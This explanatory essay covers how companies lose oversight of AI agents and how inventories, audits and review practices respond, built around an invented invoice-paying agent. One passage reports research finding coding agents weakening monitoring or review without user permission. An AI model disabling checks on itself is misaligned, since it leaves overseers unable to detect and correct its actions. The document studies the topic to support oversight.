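# How companies lose track of AI-run systems, and how inventories and audits address it

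## What it means for a company to lose track of an automated system

A company loses track of an automated system when it keeps the system running but no longer knows what the system does or who would stop it. The problem is older than AI. A nightly database job, for example, can keep running long after the employee who set it up has left. The problem has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each step. While a forgotten database job repeats one operation, a forgotten agent keeps making decisions, some of which spend money or change records.

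### An invented case

At a hypothetical wholesaler with about 200 staff, an analyst in accounts payable builds an agent that reads incoming invoices, matches them against purchase orders and pays any invoice under €5,000. She writes its rules for which suppliers it may pay, how far a price may differ from the order and which freight surcharges to accept. For a year, she reviews its payments every Friday and corrects any mistakes.

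In March she moves to the sales department. Nobody takes over the agent, and because suppliers are still paid on time, nobody notices that the Friday checks have stopped. On 1 June the company signs a new contract with its haulier that removes a €60 fuel surcharge. The haulier's billing department keeps charging it by mistake, the agent's rules still allow it, and the agent pays it about 40 times a week. In September a bookkeeper notices and writes to a team mailbox that nobody reads any more. By the time the finance director finds out on 2 November, the company has paid €52,800 it did not owe.

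The agent never malfunctioned. It applied its rules correctly to every invoice, and the rules were out of date.

Until March the analyst was the agent's owner, the named person answerable for a deployed system, with authority to change it or turn it off. After March the agent was an orphaned system, one that still runs after its owner has left or its purpose has ended. If she had built it on her team's own software subscription and never told the IT department, it was also an unregistered system, one that people use but the firm's official records do not list. Such systems are commonly called "shadow AI". The two conditions can occur separately. Many registers list a system under the name of someone who left years ago, and a careful owner may run an agent that appears in no register. The usual remedy for gaps in the records is an inventory, a maintained list of a firm's AI systems that gives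 each one's owner, purpose, access and review dates.

Suppose the wholesaler also required a supervisor to sign off the agent's payments each Monday, and the supervisor signed without opening the file. This is nominal review, in which a person formally approves something without really examining it. It can be worse than having no approval step, because other people see the signature and assume that somebody has checked the payments.

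The detection lag is the time between the start of a fault and the moment someone able to act learns of it. In the invented case it runs for 22 weeks, from 1 June to 2 November. The bookkeeper's discovery in September does not end it, because she could neither change the agent nor stop the payments. Real lags can be far shorter and still allow harm. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* mentions an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. An agent with wide access can do more harm in two hours than an invoice agent could in a year, so the length of a lag means little unless we also know what the system could access.

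Once the finance director knows about the surcharge, she will probably want to know what else the agent has got wrong since March. She could investigate with a retrospective log review, which is a search of stored records for problems that people missed when they occurred. The review depends on the agent having kept usable records.

### The four things a firm must know

To oversee a system it runs, a firm has to know that the system exists, who owns it, what it is doing, and who will act if it goes wrong. Neglect is the failure to keep up any part of this oversight. It can happen by choice (a manager decides the checks cost too much), by drift (the checks lapse and nobody restarts them), or through ignorance (nobody in charge has heard of the system).

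Monitoring means collecting and examining records of what a system does while it runs. Oversight also requires the authority and capacity to act on what those records show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines oversight as one or more people monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The paper also insists that oversight is deliberate. Having competent people nearby is not enough; a firm has to assign particular people to oversight and train them. At the wholesaler, dozens of employees could have caught the surcharge, but none of them had been assigned to oversee the system.

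A company can keep logs of a system and still not know what the system is doing. Gaube and colleagues divide monitoring into three conditions: the overseer has the right information, can pick out the relevant signals, and interprets them correctly. The invoice agent's payment records would have met the first condition, since they listed every surcharge, but a reader who had not heard about the new haulage contract would have seen nothing odd in them.

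Knowing who owns an agent often does not settle who will act. The owner can be on holiday, lack the permissions that the job assumes, or hesitate because switching the agent off would halt payments to 300 suppliers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether the overseer is able to intervene, which includes authority, skill and willingness, from whether any intervention is feasible at that moment, given its drawbacks and risks. They write that making people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. Appointing more overseers does not necessarily help: when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the matter to the other.

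The framework is conceptual and came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They tried using it to describe oversight in four domains, but did not measure whether firms that follow it have fewer accidents. It is useful here because it shows how many separate conditions have to hold at once.

A firm can oversee a system lightly without neglecting it. Gaube and colleagues set the goal of oversight as mitigating risks "sufficiently" for a given task, so a task with lower risks can need less oversight. A quick look once a quarter may be enough for an agent that sorts meeting notes, but with an agent that pays invoices, it would leave the firm unaware of the agent's actions for months at a time.

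### What neglect is not

Some systems fail even when people oversee them properly. If the analyst had stayed, checked every Friday and still missed a cleverly forged invoice, the wholesaler would have lost money without neglecting anything. Gaube and colleagues say that human oversight cannot address all risks, and that overseers sometimes fail to detect wrong outputs. The test for neglect is whether the four things were in place when the fault occurred. This is hard to judge afterwards, because any loss looks preventable to an investigator who already knows where to look, and a firm has an interest in describing neglect as bad luck.

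Deliberate misuse is also different. If the analyst had added her cousin's company to the list of approved suppliers, the agent would have had an owner who knew exactly what it was doing and was using it to commit fraud. Neglect makes such fraud easier to hide, but assigning an owner to every agent does not stop an owner from committing it.

People most readily confuse neglect with evasion of oversight, in which an AI agent itself weakens the checks on it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on 8,600 real transcripts of AI agents writing software, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own internal traffic. The researchers found a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. This figure depends on their procedure for judging transcripts and covers only coding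 work, so it is not an estimate for invoice agents. It also does not establish that the agents meant to escape scrutiny, since an agent might disable a check merely because the check prevented it from finishing a task.

Evasion and neglect have different causes and need different remedies. Either can occur without the other; the invoice agent, for example, was neglected but behaved well. But neglect makes evasion more damaging, because an evasive act that an owner would have reversed the same afternoon can stand for months. Someone who reads an agent's records every week can notice a gap in them, but nobody reads the records of an orphaned system, so nobody notices when a check is disabled. The detection lag grows, and the agent keeps acting throughout it with whatever access it had on the day its owner left. Even after someone notices, the firm may lose more time working out who has the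 right to shut the agent down.

### Who normally supervises

Larger companies commonly divide supervision according to the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, maintains the model and reissued it on 8 July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the new text makes little change to the basic division of labour.

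The first line is management and the teams that do the work. They own the risk, design the controls and operate them day to day. The invoice agent's owner belongs in accounts payable, which is the first line for that agent. The second line consists of specialist functions, such as risk management and compliance, that advise, monitor and challenge the operating teams. Because they are outside those teams, they can notice patterns across departments. A compliance officer at the wholesaler might have asked every team each spring which agents it ran and who had taken over the agents of people who had changed jobs.

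The third line is internal audit, a unit inside the firm that tests whether controls work. It is independent of management because it reports to the board and may not make management's decisions. An auditor who had written the invoice agent's rules could not credibly test them. Some firms also give the head of internal audit risk or compliance duties, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* require safeguards when they do.

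The board sits above all three lines. The IIA's *Three Lines Model Updated* made the governing body ultimately accountable for governance, and the July text that replaced it is written mainly for the board. But a board sees almost nothing at first hand, so it learns about an agent only if one of the three lines knows of the agent and reports on it.

That dependence is the model's weak point when a company loses track of a system. If accounts payable has forgotten the agent, the compliance staff won't know to challenge it, and neither will the auditors know to test it, since they usually plan their work from lists of known systems. Sharing information between the lines would help, but few firms do it well. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a supplier of audit software. Sixty per cent of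 their organisations had not started coordinating these functions or were at an early stage, and 9% of respondents called their organisation's effort mature. Smaller firms may lack some of the lines. Internal audit is not compulsory for every organisation, and a wholesaler with 200 staff could easily have none.

A few AI developers have begun to involve people from outside. In an embedded assessment, a company gives outside evaluators employee-like access to carry out a review. In September 2026, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned to give evaluators from several organisations this kind of access.

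### The scale in 2026

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at companies of all sizes in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their firm was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller firms, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents most often reported agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. McKinsey defines an agent as an AI system that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow autonomously, which is close to the definition given above.

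Thirty-two per cent of the survey's respondents also said that their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build it with AI coding agents. Bought software comes with a supplier, a contract and usually an invoice, so somebody at the company is reminded that it exists. When an employee builds a tool in-house, that employee may be the only person who is responsible for it or knows about it.

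These are respondents' own descriptions of their firms, and "scaling" can mean many things. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, describes more limited use. Three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority run them in meaningful production beyond something like a chatbot. Both accounts can be true if many firms use the word "agent" loosely. Forrester also finds that more than half of enterprises report agents spreading without coordination, and it advises that every agent have a named owner. Neither source gives the number of agents at a typical company.

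Anthropic has published a count of the agents working in part of its operations. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's main internal platform. The number comes from the company itself, and an AI developer is far from a typical user of agents, but no person could follow that much work by reading along. Software screens every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 actions.

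People review only a small share of the agents' activity. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a separate system examines that activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases then reach a person. Whether 50 is enough depends on how many of the other flagged transcripts also needed a person's attention, and the published figures do not include that number.

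## Why firms spend too little on checking

Whether a company checks its agents enough is partly a financial question, because beyond some point further checks cost more than they save. A check is worth paying for when the reduction in the probability of a failure, multiplied by the loss the failure would cause, exceeds the cost of the check.

Suppose an agent has a 4% chance of failing in any year without checks, and a failure would cost $10 million. A checking programme costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 1%. The expected loss would fall from $400,000 a year to $100,000. This saves $300,000, which is $100,000 more than the programme costs, so the company should run it.

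Now suppose half of the loss falls on people outside the company who cannot make the company compensate them. Checking then saves the company only $150,000. If it considers only its own money, it does not check, which leaves it $50,000 a year better off but raises the outsiders' expected loss by $150,000 a year. With these figures, the company has a financial reason to check only if it bears more than two-thirds of the loss.

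A manager knows the price of checking far better than the probability or size of a loss, although even the price is easy to underestimate. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a 2026 paper on reduced supervision, points out that verification still takes work after a person stops approving each step, because somebody must decide beforehand what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation, and somebody must validate the result afterwards and repair any damage. Testing everything in advance is rarely an alternative. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), thorough tests of agents that take many steps cost so much that most firms deploying them cannot afford reliable coverage.

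*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review in which six people spent about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, examining a published argument that one of Google DeepMind's models was safe. The paper also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a faulty software deployment sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, a four-person-month review costs $80,000. It would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of a loss as large as Knight Capital's by one in 5,750. The cost appears in the budget, but hardly anyone can tell whether a given review lowers the risk by that much.

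### How clean results end checking

A firm can also follow the rule carefully and still end up checking nothing. Suppose each check of a payment costs $20 and reliably prevents a fault that would cost $50,000. The firm starts with no idea how often the agent goes wrong, so it treats every fault rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). At a fault rate p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging all possible rates, weighted by that chance, gives an expected fault rate of 1/(n + 2).

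After 100 clean checks, the expected fault rate is one in 102, and the next check is worth about $490. After 1,000, it is worth about $50. After roughly 2,500, its value falls to its $20 cost, and the firm stops. By then the firm has spent about $50,000, the cost of a single fault, without catching anything. A firm that planned further ahead would keep checking longer, because each check also yields information it can use later, but the value of that information also shrinks with every clean result.

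The formula assumes a constant fault rate, but developers update the models that agents run on, and the suppliers, contracts and prices that agents deal with change too. Once the checks end, the firm's estimate stays at one in 2,500 because no new evidence comes in. If a change raised the true rate to one in 100, each unchecked payment would carry an expected loss of $500, or 25 times the price of a check, but the firm's old estimate would still give it no reason to resume checking. The wholesaler's invoice agent went wrong in much this way, after a year of Friday reviews and a new haulage contract. Reviewers' attention also tends to fade over a long run of clean results, but a firm following the formula would stop checking even if they stayed attentive.

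### The maintenance trap

Manufacturers faced a similar problem with machine maintenance long before companies deployed AI agents. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to explain why companies often abandon practices they know are worthwhile.

In Repenning and Sterman's account, the output of a process depends on how many hours people work and on the capability of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. Maintenance, training and improvement build capability slowly, and it erodes when neglected. A manager who has fallen behind target can demand longer hours or take hours away from maintenance. Cutting maintenance raises output at once, because the machines do not break down the next day. Repenning and Sterman call the interval before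 breakdowns rise a "grace period". When breakdowns do rise, output falls behind again and repairs take up the mechanics' time, leaving even less for maintenance. The firm then needs ever more effort to produce the same amount, a condition they call the capability trap.

Managers seldom recognise the trap, because their own experience misleads them. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who demands six more hours of productive work per person each week. The staff find two hours by cutting breaks and the other four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours of work, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold. Capability may not fall until months later, when the manager is more likely to blame the workers again than to remember the original demand. Workers add to the confusion by hiding their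 shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars club" because everyone overstated the progress on their own part.

Firms also reward people more for rescuing failing projects than for preventing failures. The title of Repenning and Sterman's paper, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened", comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. A project leader told them that he owed his career to delivering programmes in difficult situations. A rescue is a visible achievement, but someone who prevents a failure can show only what the work cost and cannot prove that anything would have gone wrong. Over time, the rescuers fill senior posts and tend to promote people like themselves.

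The chemical company Du Pont shows how expensive the trap can become. A 1991 comparison found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders did, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Earlier cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, and emergency repairs had taken its place. Du Pont then used a simulation game to teach staff about the trap and began moving work back to prevention. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Plants were not assigned to the programme at random, so better-run sites may have joined first.

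Getting out of this pattern usually raises costs before it lowers them. At BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. The average time between pump failures later grew from 12 months to 58. A manager who judged the programme by those first six months would probably have cancelled it.

Repenning and Sterman did not study AI agents, which don't wear out physically as machines do. But a firm's ability to check an agent decays as test cases go out of date and the people who know what a correct result looks like move to other jobs. An accounts department that drops its Friday review immediately gains several hours a week. If errors surface a year later, the staff may spend more time than that on refunds and corrections, which makes it harder to find time to restart the review.

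Software teams are a closer comparison. In *Capability Erosion Dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software development organisations whose capabilities diverged despite similar technology and settings. They used a simulation to explain how well-meaning managers can erode capability. As managers adjust the workload step by step to find the best level, they systematically overload their staff.

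### When automation gets cheaper faster than verification

Even a firm that avoids the trap may find checking harder to afford as AI improves. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of having a machine do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having a person check the result. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, but the argument applies to any agent whose work people must check.

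Their simplified model ranks all tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest). Automating task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Verifying it costs w × t/S, where w is an expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time before the result proves right or wrong. That time is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. In the model, a long wait makes verification expensive even if the inspection takes minutes, because the expert remains answerable for the outcome until then. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage w, and they can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget B.

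The share of tasks worth automating is therefore w × K, up to 100%. If that share starts at 40%, doubling K raises it to 80%, and doubling K again brings it to 100%. The cost of verification does not depend on K, so the share of tasks that people can afford to verify stays the same. As K grows, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, a region that Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone".

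Automation can also make verification more expensive. In the model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising it in simulations, and they lose it at a steady rate. If automation halves the practical work and no simulated practice replaces it, their total experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. An accounts department that hires no junior bookkeepers may one day have nobody who can tell whether a surcharge is correct.

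Catalini and colleagues also generalise the example of the firm that bears half the loss. In their model, each firm pays the whole cost of its checks but bears only a fraction of the harm its unchecked agents cause. When that fraction is below one, firms check less than would be best for everyone, and as it approaches zero, they stop checking. For a given fraction, a firm's best verification budget rises with the number of agents it runs, because it has more to lose. The budget falls as the agents become more reliable, for the same reason that clean results ended the checks on payments.

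Much of this follows from how the researchers set up the model. They included computing power in the cost of automation but not in the cost of human verification, so the gap was bound to widen as computing grew. The core model takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given, although the researchers concede that wages would rise if expert verifiers became scarce and that liability rules could change the budget. Once a machine can perform a check, such as a standard software test, the model reclassifies it as execution, the work that machines do. The claim that verification stays scarce is therefore hard to refute, because verification is defined as the part that nobody has automated.

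Catalini and colleagues allow for AI systems that check other AI systems, but they assume that the two will share blind spots and apply a large penalty for this without measuring it. They only sketch liability and market failure, leaving the full treatment for later. They point out that the first widely used AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose results a user can judge in seconds. The pattern fits their model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that early systems did these things well. The argument is most convincing for work whose errors take a long time to show, as with the invoice agent's surcharges.

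### Divided responsibility and the pressure to deploy

In most companies, several teams could check an agent, and each may leave the job to another. In the earlier example of a $10 million loss, suppose that accounts payable and the IT department could each run the $200,000 programme. One programme catches three-quarters of failures and cuts the yearly chance of the loss from 4% to 1%. Adding the second would cut it to 0.25%, which saves only $75,000, less than the programme costs, so the company should run just one. But if each team assumes that the other is running it, like the two overseers in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, neither does, and the risk stays at 4%.

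Separate budgets within a firm can also weaken the incentive to check. If accounts payable pays for the checks but the legal and customer service departments would pay for a failure, the accounts payable manager has as little reason to check as a firm whose losses fall on outsiders. A buyer may rely on the vendor's tests, even though the vendor has never seen the buyer's contracts. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that other firms can use for free, so each firm has a reason to wait for others to do the checking.

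Competition makes checking more expensive. Suppose the programme also delays each new version of the agent and loses the firm $150,000 a year in business. Checking now costs $350,000 and saves $300,000, so even a firm that bears the whole loss has no reason to do it. If the lost customers buy the same service from a rival, the $150,000 is a cost to the firm but not to the economy, so the firm checks less than would be best overall. Customers could correct this by paying more for checked work, but they often cannot tell it from unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues expect cheap, unaudited agents to crowd out audited ones in such a market. In an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Catalini argues that competitive pressure makes it unrealistic to limit AI to assisting people, and recommends building monitoring into its use instead.

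A survey by the consultancy Deloitte suggests that many firms plan to use agents before they have the means to oversee them. For its 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* report, Deloitte questioned 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisations' AI programmes. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte's examples of what the others lacked include clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and records of the full chain of an agent's actions. Yet 74% expected their company to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. At least 53% therefore expected such use but lacked mature governance when surveyed.

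These figures are the respondents' own judgments, and Deloitte sells advice on AI. The figures also do not prove that firms were spending too little, since some may run only low-risk agents and others may build a governance model before they use agents widely.

### The case for light checking

A firm may be right to check very little. In the earlier payments example, a check costs $20 and a fault costs $50,000. Suppose that faults begin only after a change in the agent or its surroundings, which happens about once every million payments, and that the firm repairs the agent as soon as it catches a fault. Checking a random 5% of payments costs an average of $1 per payment. Each faulty payment has a one-in-20 chance of being checked, so on average 19 get through before the firm catches one. Those 19 cost $950,000, or $0.95 for each of the million payments.

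| Share of payments checked | Cost of checks per payment | Cost of missed faults per payment | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | $0.50 | $1.95 | $2.45 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $0.95 | $1.95 |
| 10% | $2.00 | $0.45 | $2.45 |
| 100% | $20.00 | $0.00 | $20.00 |

Checking one payment in 20 is the cheapest of these choices, and checking all of them costs about ten times as much. But if a firm stops checking entirely, the losses continue until somebody outside the checking process notices them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also argues that more supervision is not always better. It recommends concentrating attention before consequential changes that would be hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the person who delegated it.

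*Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning, 2016) models firms that cut long-term investment to meet their earnings targets. A firm whose capability is well above a critical threshold can do this with few lasting consequences, while a firm below it can tip into an accelerating decline. The model helps explain why so many companies seem to cut corners safely. It also means that a manager's past success with cuts is a poor guide to the next one, unless the manager knows where the threshold lies.

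The law could give firms that check too little a reason to check more. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its agents cause whether or not it was careless, together with mandatory insurance and requirements to keep audit trails. In the example with the $10 million loss, raising the firm's share of the loss from one-half to just over two-thirds would be enough to make checking worthwhile. Liability works less well against a firm that cannot pay. A company with assets of $3 million can lose no more than that, so the checking programme saves it at most $90,000 a year but still costs $200,000.

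Compulsory insurance would cover the rest of the loss, but it can also weaken the incentive to check. If the insurer pays for every failure and charges all firms the same premium, checking saves the insured firm nothing. To restore the incentive, the insurer would have to identify the firms that check and lower their premiums by more than $200,000 a year. The checks save the insurer $300,000 in expected claims, so it could afford the discount, but it would need reliable records of what each firm does. Catalini and colleagues therefore list standard incident reports and auditable records of agents' actions among the conditions for insurance to work.

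Cheaper checks could close the gap without changing the law. If a check cost $0.20 instead of $20, the firm in the payments example would continue until it had about 250,000 clean results. People also respond to the effort involved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort, or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Those studies did not test the review tools that the paper proposes, and nearly all of the paper's evidence on oversight comes from before agents could carry out long tasks.

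Software can check an agent's work far more cheaply than people can, provided it catches the agent's mistakes. If an automated checker is so similar to the agent that it misses nine out of ten of the agent's faults, it may still be worth running at $0.20 a check. But a firm that assumed it caught every fault would underestimate the fault rate tenfold, and might dismiss the human reviewers who would have found the rest. The firm could estimate how much the software misses by having people recheck a random sample of the payments it passed.

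### Evidence that would tell the two apart

A firm that does not look for faults will find few, however many there are, so a lack of known failures does not show whether it checks enough. The firm could test this directly by having people who know the work examine a random sample from agents it no longer checks. If the losses they uncover, including those to outsiders, exceed the cost of the examination, the firm was checking too little. If the losses are smaller, stopping was reasonable for the period the sample covers. Repeating the test after a model update or a new contract would show whether faults had increased unnoticed.

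Researchers could use changes in the law to test whether firms check too little. When one country makes companies bear more of the losses their AI agents cause, researchers could compare them with similar companies elsewhere. If the companies check more and total losses fall by more than the extra checks cost, the earlier level of checking was too low. If losses barely change, the earlier level was probably efficient. Within a single firm, several years of timesheets could reveal a capability trap, in which hours spent on corrections rise as hours spent on checks fall.

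Fault rates are expensive to measure when faults are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent's fault rate is below one in 2,500, the rate below which checks cost more than they saved in the payments example, an examiner needs about 7,500 consecutive checks that find no fault. At $20 each, those checks cost $150,000. Few firms would spend that much to find out whether skipping the $20 checks was justified, but an insurer or regulator could pool samples from many firms that run similar agents and divide the cost among them.

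## How people assigned to review stop reviewing

A person assigned to check an AI system's work may stop doing it without anyone deciding that they should. The supervisor at the wholesaler who signs off Monday's payments without opening the file may well have opened it for the first few weeks. Researchers studied this kind of decline in industrial plants and aircraft decades before AI agents existed, and found it in experts and conscientious people as well as in careless ones.

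### Watching a machine do the work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers contradict themselves when they automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person no longer practises the task, so their skill fades, and they need it only when something has gone wrong and the task is hardest. Operators who once did the job by hand can draw on that experience for years, but the operators who replace them never gain it.

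Bainbridge also noted that even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for long when almost nothing happens. Plants made operators log readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Someone who signs off on an agent's payments every week can likewise start signing without checking them.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on two related failures, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is giving a machine's advice too much weight. It leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged, as when a supervisor overlooks a duplicate payment because the agent raised no warning. It also leads them to follow wrong advice even when other information in front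 of them contradicts it, as when a supervisor approves a payment the agent marked "matched" although the purchase order on the desk shows a different amount. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, so a memo telling the supervisor to be more careful would probably change little.

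Rare faults are also harder to catch than common ones, because people who seldom find anything give up each search sooner. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

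If those rates applied to payments, an agent that got 10% of 600 payments wrong would make 60 errors, and a reviewer would miss about ten of them. An agent that got 1% wrong would make six errors, and the reviewer would miss about two. The better agent still does less damage, but although it makes only a tenth as many errors, the reviewer misses about a fifth as many. The volunteers were scanning pictures in a laboratory, so the figures for someone reading invoices could be different.

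### An experiment with recruiters

A reviewer may also choose to look less carefully because the machine is good. Dell'Acqua modelled this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* and tested the model on professional recruiters. In a simplified version of the model, a reviewer gains one point for a correct decision and loses a tenth of a point for the effort of looking properly, which always reveals the right answer. Looking is then worthwhile only if the machine's advice has less than a 90% chance of being right. A reviewer whose machine is right 85% of the time therefore always looks and makes no mistakes, while one whose machine is right 95% of the time accepts its advice and is wrong once in 20, so the better machine leads to worse decisions. The firm in the payments example stopped checking because of a similar calculation.

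For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and added a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a software engineering post, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adults that had tested their mathematics, so each application had a correct answer.

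Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to receive no advice or advice from one of three sources: an algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, and one that reported the correct answer. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their source was. They practised on 12 applications, with feedback after each decision. The analysis covers the remaining 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

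The table adds the estimated effect of each kind of advice to the average for recruiters who received none.

| Advice | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Correct answer | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else, a difference far too large to be chance. They did not open significantly more sections of the applications, the other measure of effort. Those with the better algorithm spent about as long as recruiters with no advice at all. These times fit better with weaker advice making recruiters look harder than with the paper's title, which suggests that good advice put them to sleep.

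The evidence that the extra time improved decisions is much weaker. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The group with the weaker algorithm scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). More experienced recruiters accounted for most of that advantage.

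Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead uses the same numbers to argue for taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. The better algorithm was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time, so their interventions made the outcome worse. Even recruiters who received the correct answer overrode it about 15% of the time. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two algorithms with different wording ("very pleased" against "pleased", for example) as well as different percentages, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time.

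Collins's advice suits a task where someone has measured how often the machine is right and conditions stay the same, unlike the wholesaler's payments after the haulage contract changed. The recruiters worked for about an hour, so the experiment also doesn't show how attentive they would have been after a year.

### More work than one person can read

A reviewer who stays alert can still run out of time. Suppose an agent takes 600 consequential actions a day, such as payments and changes to customer accounts, and each takes two minutes to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. One reviewer who spends her entire seven-hour workday on reviews has 42 seconds for each action.

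A reviewer assigned 600 of an AI agent's actions may have time to give only 210 of them the full two minutes each. She can leave the other 390 unread or skim all 600. If the agent cannot proceed without her approval, she will probably skim, because everyone can see unread actions pile up in the queue, while a hasty approval looks the same in the records as a careful one. The firm would need three people to review everything properly, and six if the agent's output doubled.

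*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the main version. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and based their estimates on the 564 who were active for at least three months. The average number of pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

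The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

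For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that people reviewed rose from about 89 to about 211, and the number they commented on rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99. Some of that increase was due to company policy, since late in the period the firm began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

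The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This may mean that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, or that the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught. If so, the company saved a great deal of time with little harm.

The other reading is that both rates depend on how closely people check the code. The merge rate stays high if reviewers approve nearly everything, and nobody reverses a faulty change until someone finds the fault. He and colleagues treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain. They also found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, after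 adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers were therefore not reviewing AI-written code less strictly. The company could settle the question by checking a random sample of merged changes for defects.

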